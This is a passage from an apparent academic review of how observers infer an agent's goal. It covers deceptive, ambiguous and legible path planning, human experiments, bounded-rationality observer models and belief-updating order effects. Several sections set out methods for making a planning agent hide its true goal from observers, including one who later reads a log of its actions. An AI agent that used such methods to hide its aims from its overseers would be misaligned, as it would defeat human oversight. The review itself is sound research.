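On the grid used by Savas and colleagues, the exaggerating agent makes only a modest detour when α is 1 or below, going just outside the area that a perfectly efficient agent might cross. It moves closer to the decoy when α is 5 or 6, and takes a shortest route when α is 20 or above. A planner that sets α too low may therefore make a detour too slight to convince a tolerant observer. If α is too high, the agent may go straight to the goal even though a small detour would have fooled a strict observer.

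*Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022) extends this kind of observer to teams of agents and derives the condition that each action must cost at least α times the natural logarithm of the number of actions available. With four moves costing 10 each, α can be at most 7.2. Above that limit, the modelled agent's gain from acting randomly may exceed the cost of moving, and the observer could expect it to wander forever. Savas and colleagues keep the totals finite by discounting later steps slightly.

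Finding the right α is difficult in situations that call for deception. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning, access to an opponent's method of recognising goals is crucial for deceiving them. Savas and colleagues assume that the agent knows the observer's cost function and α. They suggest that the agent could learn the costs from demonstrations if the observer cooperates, but an opponent has no reason to cooperate.

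### Routes shown to people

Savas and colleagues also tested exaggerated routes on people. In the first study, 320 online participants each saw part of one route on a 9-by-9 grid with walls and two goals. The route came from one of four sources:

- their own planner
- Masters and Sardina's strategy of visiting the decoy first
- a 2015 method by Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, which starts from the shortest path and gradually adjusts it to make the decoy more probable
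- the shortest path itself.

The researchers cut the routes off at 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of their length. Twenty people saw each combination of route and cut-off, named the goal they thought the agent was heading for, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

People who saw routes from the new planner guessed wrong ten times as often as those who saw the shortest path, and twice as often as those who saw the gradually adjusted path. The new planner and the decoy-first strategy both misled people up to the halfway point, but the adjusted path revealed the goal after a quarter of the trip. The new planner and the decoy-first strategy were each significantly more deceptive than the shortest and adjusted paths (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The main statistical test is harder to interpret, because its printed degrees of freedom (2 and 228) fit three kinds of route and 240 people,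 not the study's four kinds and 320 people. Either the test left out the shortest path or the figures belong to the second study.

That study had 240 participants and four goals. The decoy nearest the true goal happened to lie on the shortest path to it, so visiting the decoy first hid nothing. The new planner was significantly more deceptive. It was no better than the gradually adjusted path at producing wrong first guesses, but participants also named the second most likely goal. Counting both guesses, the new planner hid the true goal significantly better (p < 0.001). With the adjusted path, many participants whose first guess was wrong named the true goal second.

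These studies go further than Masters and Sardina's, because people need not reason like the modelled observer. They still provide little evidence about the effects of a wrong α. Savas and colleagues report the α behind the shortest path (20, with each step costing 1) but not the one behind their deceptive routes, and they didn't estimate the participants' own. The planner's assumption may have been close to how these people judged, or the routes may have worked despite a large error. Finding out would require showing people routes made for different values of α, much as Dragan and Srinivasa did with their ceiling on cost. Savas and colleagues leave sensitivity to the observer model to future work.

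In a study by Chen and colleagues, also with 320 participants, the deceptive plans worked, but people were biased towards goals near the starting point. The maximum-entropy model has no term for this bias, which would have an effect similar to an unequal prior. If people thought a nearby true goal was twice as likely as a distant decoy, the radius around the true goal would grow by 0.35 times α, or 1.4 units when α is 4.

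### Ambiguity as protection against a wrong model

In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out that planning against an explicit model of the observer is optimal only if the observer uses the same model, which they consider unlikely. Their two methods use Q-values, which a reinforcement learning program learns from rewards. A Q-value is the program's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action now and acting well afterwards.

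For each candidate goal, the first method from Liu and colleagues subtracts the Q-value of the best available action from that of each action taken so far, then adds up the differences. If rewards only count distance, with no discounting and no chance, each difference is minus the extra distance that the action adds. The sum is then minus the total extra distance, and their formula turns it into probabilities with α fixed at 1. The method therefore contains the standard observer model, although Liu and colleagues describe their methods as having no explicit observer model.

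The ambiguity model considers only actions that make progress towards the true goal, and picks the one that leaves the observer's probabilities for the candidate goals most evenly spread. It drops candidate goals that the agent is clearly moving away from, because an agent that tried to keep every goal plausible zigzagged. The irrationality model favours actions that make little sense for any candidate goal, and weighs this against progress towards the true one.

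Liu and colleagues first tested both models on a standard recognition program based, like the formula, on the assumption that agents act efficiently and don't deceive. They measured the probability of the likeliest false goal minus that of the true goal, averaged over the trip, so a higher score means more deception. An honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguity model −0.16, and the irrationality model −0.13 or −0.009, depending on the weight given to irrational actions. All three scores were significantly higher than the honest agent's, but some of the most irrational routes were more than four times as long as the honest one.

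Liu and colleagues then tested the methods on 69 people, who clearly didn't match the formula. They showed these people parts of the routes and told them that the agent might be hiding its destination. People were less accurate than the recognition program, even when the agent was honest. After a quarter of the trip their accuracy was close to chance, and on average they thought a false goal more likely than the honest agent's true one. The deceptive routes still misled them after three quarters of the trip, by which time the program had identified the true goal. In maps with three goals, however, people were more accurate at that point with the ambiguity model than with the honest agent. The difference was under 3 per cent, and Liu and colleagues attributed it to noise.

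A larger α would produce similarly hesitant judgements, but the warning or the difficulty of judging shortest routes by eye might also produce them. Everyone received the warning, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. It does show that the agent's route accounted for only part of the errors, since people misjudged the honest agent too.

Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, argue that ambiguity should work against any observer, because a move that brings the agent equally close to two goals doesn't distinguish them under any method of recognition. This is true when α is wrong, since two goals with equal priors and equal excess costs each have a probability of 0.5 whatever α is. But when the prior is wrong, ambiguity doesn't correct it, and an observer who starts at odds of nine to one stays there. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026),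 in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, found that the ambiguity model also fails against an observer who learns from earlier trips. Even when α is the only error, exaggeration may be the better choice. The exaggerated route in the earlier example left the true goal at 0.32 when α was wrong, compared with 0.5 under ambiguity.

### Observers who can act

Lowering the probability that an observer assigns to an agent's true goal helps the agent only if it changes what the observer does. Lewis and Miller tested this in a simulation where a pirate heads for whichever goal seems most likely and tries to reach the agent's true goal first. In 400 trials on a grid, with random starting places, the pirate caught an honest agent 64.5 per cent of the time. It caught an agent that used Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model and had full knowledge of the map 57.1 per cent of the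 time, and an agent that used Lewis and Miller's own version 54.0 per cent of the time. When an agent using the original model had to learn by trial and error, it often chose moves that were neither deceptive nor useful, and the pirate caught it 79.5 per cent of the time.

The pirate used the kind of recognition method that the planners expected, so a misspecified belief model can't explain why deception helped so little. Some detours lowered the true goal's probability without changing which goal the pirate considered most likely, so the pirate kept to the same course and the agent lost time. Other detours convinced the pirate that the agent was heading for a decoy, but the decoy lay on the pirate's way to the true goal. To avoid such mistakes, a planner would need to know where the pirate is and predict how it will move.

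Route planners still commonly assume an observer who only watches. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) presents a planner that builds on the work of Savas and colleagues and replans every few steps, so its user can change the goals or the amount of deception along the way. The planner still assumes a passive observer who expects an optimal path, and Fang and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

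A planner from 2025 instead allows for an observer who can intervene. It uses the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker can do by learning something before acting. In simulations where the observer intervened, it found more efficient routes than a planner designed for a passive observer, provided that the intervention came while deception could still make a difference. In this comparison, the passive-observer planner had a wrong model of what the observer could do, not of how much waste the observer would tolerate.

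## How people infer the goals of agents that make mistakes

A larger α makes the modelled observer more tolerant of waste, but the observer still treats all waste alike, whereas people seem to care what caused it. If a neighbour hurries to the bus stop, checks their pockets and turns round, most onlookers will assume that they still want the bus and have left something at home. Under the standard formula, each step back towards the house lowers the probability that the neighbour wants the bus. Researchers have studied how people judge such behaviour by showing them agents that take detours, get stuck or slip up, asking what the agents' goals were, and comparing the answers with those of a Boltzmann observer.

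### An agent that plans a short way ahead

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built an observer model around an agent that thinks for a while, acts on a partial plan, and then thinks again. The agent plans as follows:

1. It draws a search budget at random. This is the number of situations it will examine before acting, about 38 on average.
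2. It searches forward from its present situation. It usually examines situations where the cost so far plus the estimated cost to the goal is low, but sometimes picks a worse one.
3. When the budget runs out, it follows the path to the last situation it examined, whether or not that path reaches the goal.
4. At the end of the path, or sooner if something unexpected happens, it searches again.

The probability of examining a situation is proportional to

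exp(−(cost so far + estimated cost to the goal)/γ)

where γ sets how erratic the search is. This looks like the Boltzmann rule, but it governs what the agent considers while planning. Once the agent has a partial plan, it carries it out exactly.

The observer keeps a collection of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. After every move it extends the plans that have run out, gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move, and drops the ones that have become very unlikely.

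Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried this on a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, in which an agent crosses a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Each key opens one door and is then used up. In one run, the agent wants the blue gem, which lies behind more than one locked door. It should first collect two keys at the bottom of the maze, but it walks past them, uses its only key on the nearest door, and gets permanently stuck.

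The limited-planning observer recognises this as a failed attempt to reach the blue gem. It assumes the agent ignores doors when estimating distances, so a spot behind the first door looks close to the gem. A short search can easily end there, before the agent discovers that it needs another key. An agent that wants the blue gem will therefore make this mistake fairly often, while one that wants the red or yellow gem has little reason to open that door. The observer's probability for blue rises as the agent turns towards the door. It stays high after the agent has used the key, because the observer has already explained the move as part of a reasonable plan that did not look far enough ahead.

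A Boltzmann observer assumes that the agent knows the full cost of every option and occasionally makes a wrong move. Such an agent would know that opening the door puts the blue gem out of reach, so the observer treats opening it as evidence against blue. In this run, the observer rated the red gem most likely, and its beliefs stopped changing once no gem was reachable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried the excess-cost formula, which needs the lowest cost of reaching each goal from the current state. When no gem was reachable, the formula's probabilities returned to one third for each gem, although it had earlier ruled out red. In another failed run, it settled on the only gem that the agent could still reach. Changing α doesn't help, because the excess cost of an unreachable goal is infinite.

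The observer models also respond differently to backtracking. In a third run, the agent unlocked a door, then had to go back for a second key. The Boltzmann observer kept rating the wrong gem as the likelier goal for some time, because it treats each backward step as a random slip, and such slips often undo earlier moves. The limited-planning observer assigns a low probability to aimless backward steps, so its estimate shifted away from the wrong gem as soon as the agent turned round.

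In a pilot study, eight people watched ten runs, six of them with detours or failures, and judged the agent's goal every six steps. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of the limited-planning observer and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann observer. In the run where the agent went back for a key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80.

Eight people is a very small sample. The Boltzmann observer also discounted future rewards by 10 per cent per step, which made it favour some gems early in a run merely because they were closer. This discounting has little to do with mistakes, but it probably explains some of the gap between 0.89 and 0.51.

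### Garbled goals, short-sighted plans and slips

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), Alanqary, Lin and colleagues ran larger experiments with an agent that can make three kinds of mistake. It can garble its goal, such as by spelling "cwoer" when it means "cower". It can fail to plan far enough ahead, as in the gem maze. Or it can slip and do something it hadn't planned. Someone who turns back for their keys one step out of the house has perhaps just slipped, but someone who turns back at the bus stop has more likely planned badly.

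The researchers compared the full model with versions that each lacked one type of mistake, and with a Boltzmann observer. In the gem maze, they used 16 runs and analysed the answers of 18 people. The maze's goals are too simple to garble, so the full model included only planning errors and slips. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The full model for this task included all three types of mistake, and 27 people each watched 10 of 16 runs.

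The full model matched people best overall, with correlations of 0.88 in the maze and 0.89 in Block Words. The results for each type of mistake were more mixed:

| Mistake in the run | Gem maze | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled goal | Not tested | Full model ahead of the Boltzmann observer and of the version without garbled goals |
| Short-sighted plan | Full model best; Boltzmann observer and the version without planning errors much worse | Boltzmann observer also did well; full model slightly behind the best |
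| Slip | Boltzmann observer and the version without planning errors slightly ahead of the full model | Full model slightly behind the best; version without slips worst |

The Boltzmann observer did well on planning errors in Block Words, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, and an error that small is hard to tell from a slip. It did badly when the error was large or permanent. In one maze run, as soon as the agent opened the first door, people recognised that it wanted the red gem, though they could see that it would never reach it. At the same moment, the Boltzmann observer lowered its probability for red and raised it for yellow, the only gem that needed no key. When the agent spelled "cwoer", people understood that it meant "cower", while the Boltzmann observer gave "cower" and "power" equal weight until the agent corrected the spelling.

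The correlations overstate how well all the models predict people's judgements, because Alanqary and colleagues tuned each model separately to every run to get the best match with people's answers. They reasoned that observers adjust their expectations to the individual they are watching. That may be true, but with this tuning the correlations measure how well a model can fit judgements people have already made. A planner has to predict those judgements before anyone has seen the plan.

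### Short cuts that people overlook

So far this section has covered agents that plan badly, but observers also have limits. The unused short cut in Baker and colleagues' maze was easy to see because there was only one wall with one gap. In a cluttered scene, people may not realise that there was a better route.

Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, tested how people infer the goal of an agent that collects parts to build an item. The map had several copies of each part, so the agent could build the same item in many ways. Forty-seven people in Japan saw the beginning of the agent's route in nine scenes and rated how likely each of four items was to be its goal.

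The full inverse planning model sums over all the ways of building an item, and gives less weight to a higher-cost way when there are lower-cost ones. Nakahashi and Yamada's alternative favours plans that are easy to predict from the moves the observer has seen. For each plan, it replaces the probability of the moves given the plan with the probability of the plan given the moves, which falls exponentially with the cost of the rest of the plan. These plans are predictable from the start of the route, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's predictable plan is the one an observer would expect if they knew the goal.

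People's average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the alternative model and at 0.77 with the full model. The full model did worse when the agent had more types of part left to collect, and so more possible routes (r = −0.71, p = 0.03). The alternative model did not. But the researchers designed the scenes and the list of items so that the two models would disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary scenes. The full model fitted a few participants better, which suggests that some people do look for the better route.

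This matters for any legible plan that works by passing up a shortcut. Swinging to the left makes bottle B seem an unlikely goal only if the person watching can see that it is a poor way to reach B. On a crowded map, they may think the route is a sensible way to reach the wrong goal.

Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, found similar limits with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Participants first tried to solve puzzles, some of which were impossible. They took about 15 steps on average to realise a puzzle had no solution, so they were evidently planning as they went. Participants then watched other players and judged which of two squares each was aiming for. The analysis covers 95 people.

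Before seeing any moves, people thought the player was slightly more likely to be pursuing a reachable goal than an impossible one. In one set of puzzles, they gave the reachable goal a probability of 0.56, which fell to 0.24 after the player moved towards the impossible goal. People were thus quite willing to believe that a player was pursuing a goal they couldn't reach.

A model of a player who plans as they go matched these judgements much better than Ramírez and Geffner's cost-based method, which Masters and Sardina used to score their deceptive routes. But the comparison put the cost-based method at a disadvantage, because in two of the three sets of puzzles Zhang and colleagues had designed the moves so that it would rate both goals equally.

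People also started out with unequal priors that favoured the easier goal. A simple rule predicted these priors well (r = 0.91). Under this rule, a goal's difficulty is 5 plus the length of its shortest solution, up to a limit, and its prior is inversely proportional to its difficulty. For two goals 5 and 15 moves away, the difficulties are 10 and 20, so the nearer goal has a prior of 0.67. Chen and colleagues' participants had a similar bias towards goals near the start.

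People can treat even a pause as evidence of a player's goal. In puzzles with one easy and one hard goal, people put the probability of the easy goal at 0.69 before the player moved. This rose to 0.86 if the player made the crucial move quickly, but only to 0.75 if the player thought for a long time first. Across all the puzzles, however, adding thinking time to the model did not improve its fit.

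### When the agent knows what it is doing

The Boltzmann rule can closely match people's inferences when the agent is competent. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) showed 60 people an arrangement of blocks and someone's first action, and asked which of two final arrangements the person wanted. In other trials, they showed the final arrangement and asked for the first action. Their model applies the Boltzmann rule to complete plans, so plans whose movements take less energy are more probable. The model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.88.

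The model did significantly worse without gravity, whereas the choice of cost function and the tolerance for waste made little difference. Gravity matters because pulling out one block may let the blocks above it drop into place, so a plan that looks incomplete can be the best one. The study provides less evidence about mistakes, because participants saw only a first action, so a plan had little time to go wrong.

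Other recent work still treats the agent as roughly efficient but changes what it is assumed to know. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the agent follows the Boltzmann rule but calculates costs from the situation it believes it is in, so an observer can explain a detour by a false belief. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer from a driver's actions which objects the driver attends to. They tested their method on simulated drivers and have not shown that people watching a driver reason this way.

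### A courier without a key

A small example shows what a planner could get wrong. A courier robot starts in a corridor. The door of office A is 6 units to the west and locked, and its key is 3 units to the east. Office B is open and lies 2 units up a side passage that begins at A's door. The shortest trip to A fetches the key first and is 3 + 9 = 12 units long, while the shortest trip to B is 6 + 2 = 8 units. The courier walks straight to A's door without the key, turns round, and goes back for it.

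At the door, the excess cost is 6 + 18 − 12 = 12 for A and 0 for B. With equal priors, even a tolerant Boltzmann observer with α = 4 assigns A a probability of only 0.05. Suppose another observer allows for planning errors and thinks that a courier bound for A would overlook the lock three times in ten, and that one bound for B would turn back at A's door once in a hundred trips. This observer assigns A a probability of 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 1) = 0.23 when the courier reaches the door, and 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.01) = 0.97 when it turns back.

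| Position of the courier | A's probability, Boltzmann observer (α = 4) | A's probability, observer who allows for planning errors |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, before setting off | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At A's door, without the key | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 1 unit back towards the key | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Back at the start | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| At the key | 0.82 | at least 0.97 |

Suppose the person watching allows for planning errors, but the planner uses the Boltzmann model. If the courier is going to B and wants to make this clear, the planner will predict a belief in B of 0.95 at A's door and add no further signal. The person's belief in B is only 0.77, so they may get up to fetch the key. If the courier is going to A and really did forget the key, the planner will estimate after the turn that the person has almost ruled out A. It may then spend effort on an exaggerated movement to restore a belief the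 person still holds.

A deceptive planner taking the courier to A might deliberately choose the same trip to suggest B, which doubles the trip from 12 units to 24. The planner predicts that the person will think B more probable until the courier is back at the start, with 12 units to go. In fact, the person favours A as soon as the courier turns round, with 18 units to go. The planner would also overlook a shorter deception. A courier bound for B could walk to A's door, take one step back as if it had forgotten the key, and then go to B. This adds only 2 units, and a person who believed the mistake was real would be almost sure that the goal was A.

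### Whether the right ranking is enough

The Boltzmann model could be defended on the grounds that it only needs to rank the goals correctly. The last deceptive point depends only on their order, and an opponent who can guard only one place will guard the most likely one. Experiments by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give this defense some support. Besides the runs they showed to people, they tested both observers on simulated agents, some efficient and some short-sighted. The table shows the results three quarters of the way through each run.

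| Task | True goal ranked first, limited-planning observer | True goal ranked first, Boltzmann observer | True goal's average probability, limited-planning observer | True goal's average probability, Boltzmann observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67% | 86% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Gem maze (3 goals) | 74% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Block Words (5 goals) | 91% | 96% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Network attacks (20 goals) | 87% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.53 |

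The Boltzmann observer ranked the true goal first more often in every task, even where it gave that goal a much lower probability. It was helped somewhat because the researchers let it prepare on the test situations in advance. The table also reports whether the observers were right, but a planner needs to know what people will think, even when they are wrong.

The reply fails when the agent visibly makes a mistake. In the failed maze runs, the Boltzmann observer ranked the wrong gem first, and in the courier example its ranking was wrong for the whole walk back to the start. Nakahashi and Yamada's participants also tended to choose a different item than the one full inverse planning ranked first. These exceptions are a problem for legible and deceptive planners, because the detours they take to influence the observer can easily look like mistakes.

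Many planners also need to know the probability the observer assigns to each goal, not just how the observer ranks the goals. The legibility score is calculated from these probabilities, so a planner that gets the ranking right can still misjudge how much a detour will help. Persiani and Hellström likewise require a legible planner to estimate the observer's full probability distribution over the goals.

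All these studies measure what people infer from movements the researchers chose. Nobody used the better-fitting observer models to plan a legible or deceptive route and then showed it to people, so how much a planner would gain from these models is unknown.

Such a planner would also be harder to build. In the courier example, the observer who allows for planning errors gives A a probability of 0.50 at the start and 0.97 when the courier returns to the same place. Because the belief depends on the route, Savas and colleagues' fixed penalty for each position would no longer work without changes. The limited-planning observer is also slow, averaging 0.9 seconds per observed step in the gem maze and 28 seconds in the task with 20 goals. A planner would have to repeat that calculation for every route it considered.

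## Observers who judge along the way, afterwards, or too early

People who watched the gem maze were online observers, who judged while the agent was still moving, so they could be wrong for a while and then correct themselves. A planner designed to influence such people has to manage a series of beliefs. An offline observer reads the record only after the plan is over, so the planner has just one belief to manage, but that belief also reflects how the plan ended.

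### What the ending gives away

Masters and Sardina's convoy only has to keep its destination unclear until the assassin can no longer get there in time. No detour can hide the destination from an offline observer, such as an investigator who later reads a complete log of the trip. Legibility is also trivial in this case, because a completed plan reveals its goal to anyone who sees all of it. The agent therefore has something to plan only if the record is incomplete, and to hide its goal it must leave a record that fits several endings.

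Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, built a planner for this situation. Their observer never sees the actions themselves. Whenever the agent takes an action and reaches a new state, an observation function turns the action and the state into a symbol, and the observer receives the symbol. Several different actions can produce the same one. The observer knows the starting state, the available actions, the observation function and the candidate goals, and keeps a set of states that the world might be in. For each new symbol, the observer updates the set as follows:

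1. Take every state in the current set.
2. Try every action that is possible there.
3. Keep the resulting state if the action would have produced the symbol that arrived.

A candidate goal is still possible at the end if at least one state in the final set satisfies it. A k-ambiguous plan reaches the true goal while leaving at least k candidate goals possible, and a j-legible plan reaches it while leaving at most j.

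Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate this with a port where informants report that somebody loaded a crate but not which one. In a simplified version, the dock holds one red crate, and a delivery will bring either a blue or a green one. The agent wants the red crate on the ship. The candidate goals are red aboard, blue aboard and green aboard, and the only symbols are "loaded" and "received".

| Plan | What the observer knows after the first step | What the observer knows at the end | Goals still possible |
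|---|---|---|---|
| Load the red crate, then receive the delivery | Red is aboard | Red is aboard, and a blue or green crate is on the dock | 1 |
| Receive the delivery, then load the red crate | Red and either blue or green are on the dock | Red, blue or green is aboard | 3 |

The two plans contain the same actions and have the same cost. The first is legible with j = 1, and the second is ambiguous with k = 3.

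This observer model has no α and no probabilities. The observer considers only whether a plan could have reached a goal, not whether the plan would be a wasteful way to do so. The planner therefore can't misjudge how much waste the observer tolerates, but it depends heavily on the observation function. If an informant also noted the crate's weight, and only the red crate was that heavy, the three possible goals would be reduced to one.

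Keeping track of sets of states makes planning much slower. Kulkarni and colleagues tested the method on 50 problems in each of three standard planning domains, with five candidate goals, k = 3 and j = 2. Ambiguous plans were 21 to 28 per cent longer than the best plan for the true goal. They took 145 to 206 seconds to find on average, compared with 1 to 8 seconds for the best plan. Legible plans took slightly longer to find than ambiguous ones. The averages exclude 25 of the 150 problems, which the planner failed to solve within 20 minutes.

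When the observer already knows the goal, the same method can hide or reveal how the agent reached it. The planner hides the steps by searching for observations that fit at least a set number of plans that differ enough from one another, and reveals them by searching for observations that fit only similar plans.

A follow-up, *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019), considers an agent watched by both a friend and an adversary. The agent controls what each observes, so a single plan can narrow the set of goals the friend thinks it might have while keeping the adversary's set wide.

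### An opponent who reruns the planner

An opponent who gets hold of the planning program might be able to identify the true goal. In Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati's 2018 preprint of the same title, the program searched directly for an ambiguous plan to the true goal and always produced the same plan from the same input. The opponent could run it once for each candidate goal and see which run produced the recorded observations. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity holds only if the observer has no access to the planning process, and they suggest adding random noise to the search.

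The published version has a more careful remedy:

1. Choose k candidate goals at random, making sure that the true one is among them.
2. Choose one of these k at random as a stand-in for the true goal.
3. Search for a plan that reaches the stand-in and leaves all k goals possible.
4. Keep the observations that this plan would produce, and discard the plan.
5. Among all plans that would produce the same observations, find one that reaches the true goal, and carry it out.

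An opponent who reruns the program can at best discover the stand-in, which is the true goal only once in k times. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that even an opponent with unlimited computing power has at most this chance of identifying the true goal. Step 5 requires the program to store every plan that fits the observations. In the blocks domain, this raised the average time to 197 seconds, from 141 seconds for a version that sometimes returned incorrect plans.

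The bound of 1/k assumes that the opponent had no reason beforehand to favour any of the k goals, since ambiguity does not correct unequal priors. The program may also have to use a smaller k if no plan achieves the requested value.

Even with equal priors, a person may not find k possible goals equally likely. In an example from the preprint, four blocks stand in a tower, with B on C, C on A, and A on D. The robot has to put A on B, and the decoy goals are B on C and D on C. The observer learns whether the robot unstacked, stacked, picked up or put down a block, but not which block. The shortest plan takes six steps, but the planner's takes twelve, including six after A is already on B. By the end, all three goals are consistent with what the observer has learned.

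An observer who expects efficiency would not treat them alike. B was on C before the robot moved, so spending twelve steps to achieve that makes no sense. D on C needs at least eight steps and A on B needs six, so their excess costs are 4 and 6. With equal priors and α = 1, this observer gives D on C a probability of 0.88 and A on B only 0.12. The mismatch helps a robot that wants A on B, but a robot that wanted D on C could leave the same record and would have given itself away. If the program follows the published procedure, the record gives no information about which of the k goals is the true one. This observer would therefore still be right only once in k times on average, though that average may not help an agent that has only one goal to hide.

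The twelve-step plan also protects the robot poorly against an observer who watches live. After the sixth step, A on B is the only candidate goal that could already be complete.

The definition of a legible plan also doesn't account for timing. The preprint describes a robot that assembles either a chair, from a seat, a back and legs, or a table, from a surface and legs. It suggests that the robot should begin with the seat or the back to make its purpose clear. This helps someone watching live, but it doesn't improve the j-legible score, because the full record rules out the table whether the robot handles the seat first or last.

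### Convincing somebody who is still watching

MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018), in *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, wrote a planner for the online case that tries to convince the observer as quickly as possible and may neglect the goal in the meantime. In their example, a robot arranges lettered blocks to spell BASH, and the observer thinks the word might be HABS. The efficient way to begin either word is to pick up the H and put it on the table, so that move doesn't help the observer tell them apart. The robot instead picks up the S and builds ASH. If the observer still has doubts, the robot can take the A off and put it back again.

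At each turn, the planner searches for the sequence of actions that keeps the observer's predicted beliefs closest, on average, to certainty about the true goal, then carries out only the first action. It counts the observer as convinced when the true goal's probability exceeds that of the next most likely goal by at least 1 divided by the number of goals. With two goals, the true goal needs a probability of at least 0.75.

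MacNally and colleagues then measured what happens when the planner has the wrong model of its observer. Their transparent planner always assumed a Boltzmann observer, who weighs the costs of plans. They tested it on 184 problems with three simulated observers: one close to this assumption, a strict one who rules out any goal for which the actions are not the best plan, and one who counts landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. The table covers five of the nine domains. It shows the number of actions the transparent planner needed to convince each observer, divided by the number needed by LAMA, an ordinary planner that simply pursues the goal. A ratio below 1 means that the transparent planner convinced the observer in fewer actions.

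| Domain | Observer who weighs costs | Strict observer | Observer who counts landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0.44 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Spelling with blocks | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Rover | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.78 |
| Kitchen | 0.78 | 0.44 | 1.76 |
| Network intrusion | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.92 |

With the observer it was designed for, the transparent planner needed only about half the actions in some domains. With the landmark observer, it did no better in three of these five domains than it would have by ignoring the observer, and in network intrusion it needed nearly twice as many actions.

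In the other two, logistics and spelling, the planner did about as well as LAMA. Taking a block off and putting it back persuades an observer who weighs costs, but it delays reaching the landmarks. MacNally and colleagues say their planner overfits to observers who reason from cost. They did not test it on people, and suggest that a study with people should also check whether they interpret the actions differently when they know the robot is trying to tell them something.

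### The same evidence in a different order

An online observer revises its belief as evidence arrives. For an ideal Bayesian, the order of the evidence does not affect the final belief, provided the pieces of evidence are independent once the goal is given. Each piece multiplies the odds by a number, and the product is the same in any order. Suppose one piece triples the odds that the robot wants bottle A and another cuts them to a third. Starting from 0.5, the probability either rises to 0.75 and returns to 0.5, or falls to 0.25 and returns to 0.5.

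The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed in 1992 that people do something simpler. In their belief-adjustment model, people start from their current belief, the anchor, and shift it in response to each new piece of evidence. The size of the shift depends on how much room there is:

after supporting evidence: new belief = old belief + w × (1 − old belief)

after contrary evidence: new belief = old belief − w × old belief

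The number w lies between 0 and 1 and reflects the strength of the evidence. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call the result a contrast or surprise effect: the stronger a belief is, the more contrary evidence lowers it and the less supporting evidence raises it.

With w = 0.5 for both pieces of evidence, a belief of 0.5 rises to 0.75 after support and then falls to 0.375 after contradiction. In the reverse order, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The later piece has more influence in both cases, which psychologists call a recency effect.

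Experiments have repeatedly found this pattern. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency effects when the evidence conflicted, and larger ones when the conflicting pieces were further apart. Training did not remove them. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants saw two clues in sequence, a plane's route and its identification, and judged whether the plane was hostile or commercial. The order of the clues affected their judgements even after they had practised on many planes and learned the correct answers, largely as Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts.

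In this model, "anchor" means the current belief, so a person who follows the model does not cling to a first impression. A viewer who is 90 per cent sure of the decoy drops to 0.45 after one contrary piece of evidence with w = 0.5, whereas a Bayesian whose odds fall to a third is still at 0.75. If people judge a moving robot in this way, a deception stops working sooner after the turn than the planner predicts. Hogarth and Einhorn expected first impressions to dominate in other conditions, such as when people judge a short, simple series only once it is complete. On their account, an offline observer might give more weight to the start of a plan than an online observer would.

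### When early steps count again

In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) expect online observers to err in the opposite direction. Their model describes what a fallible person is likely to believe about a goal. It allows a false belief to persist despite evidence against it, even when the observer has seen everything.

The main change Masters and colleagues make is to replace the prior at every step with the posterior from the step before. The standard formula always starts from the prior that the observer held before the agent moved. Their formula multiplies the latest posterior by the weight of the whole remembered path, so the early steps count again at every update. If each step contributed only its own evidence, replacing the prior would make no difference, because the steps' additions to the excess cost sum to the total. Masters and colleagues accept that their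 change can make the observer less accurate, but argue that it makes the observer more like a person.

In the bottle scene, for example, the hand moves 4 units straight towards B, then turns and moves 8 units straight to A. The priors are equal and α is 1 throughout.

| Distance travelled | A's probability, standard observer | A's probability, whole path recounted every 4 units | A's probability, whole path recounted every 2 units |
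|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units, just before the turn | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 8 units, halfway from the turn to A | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 12 units, at A | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

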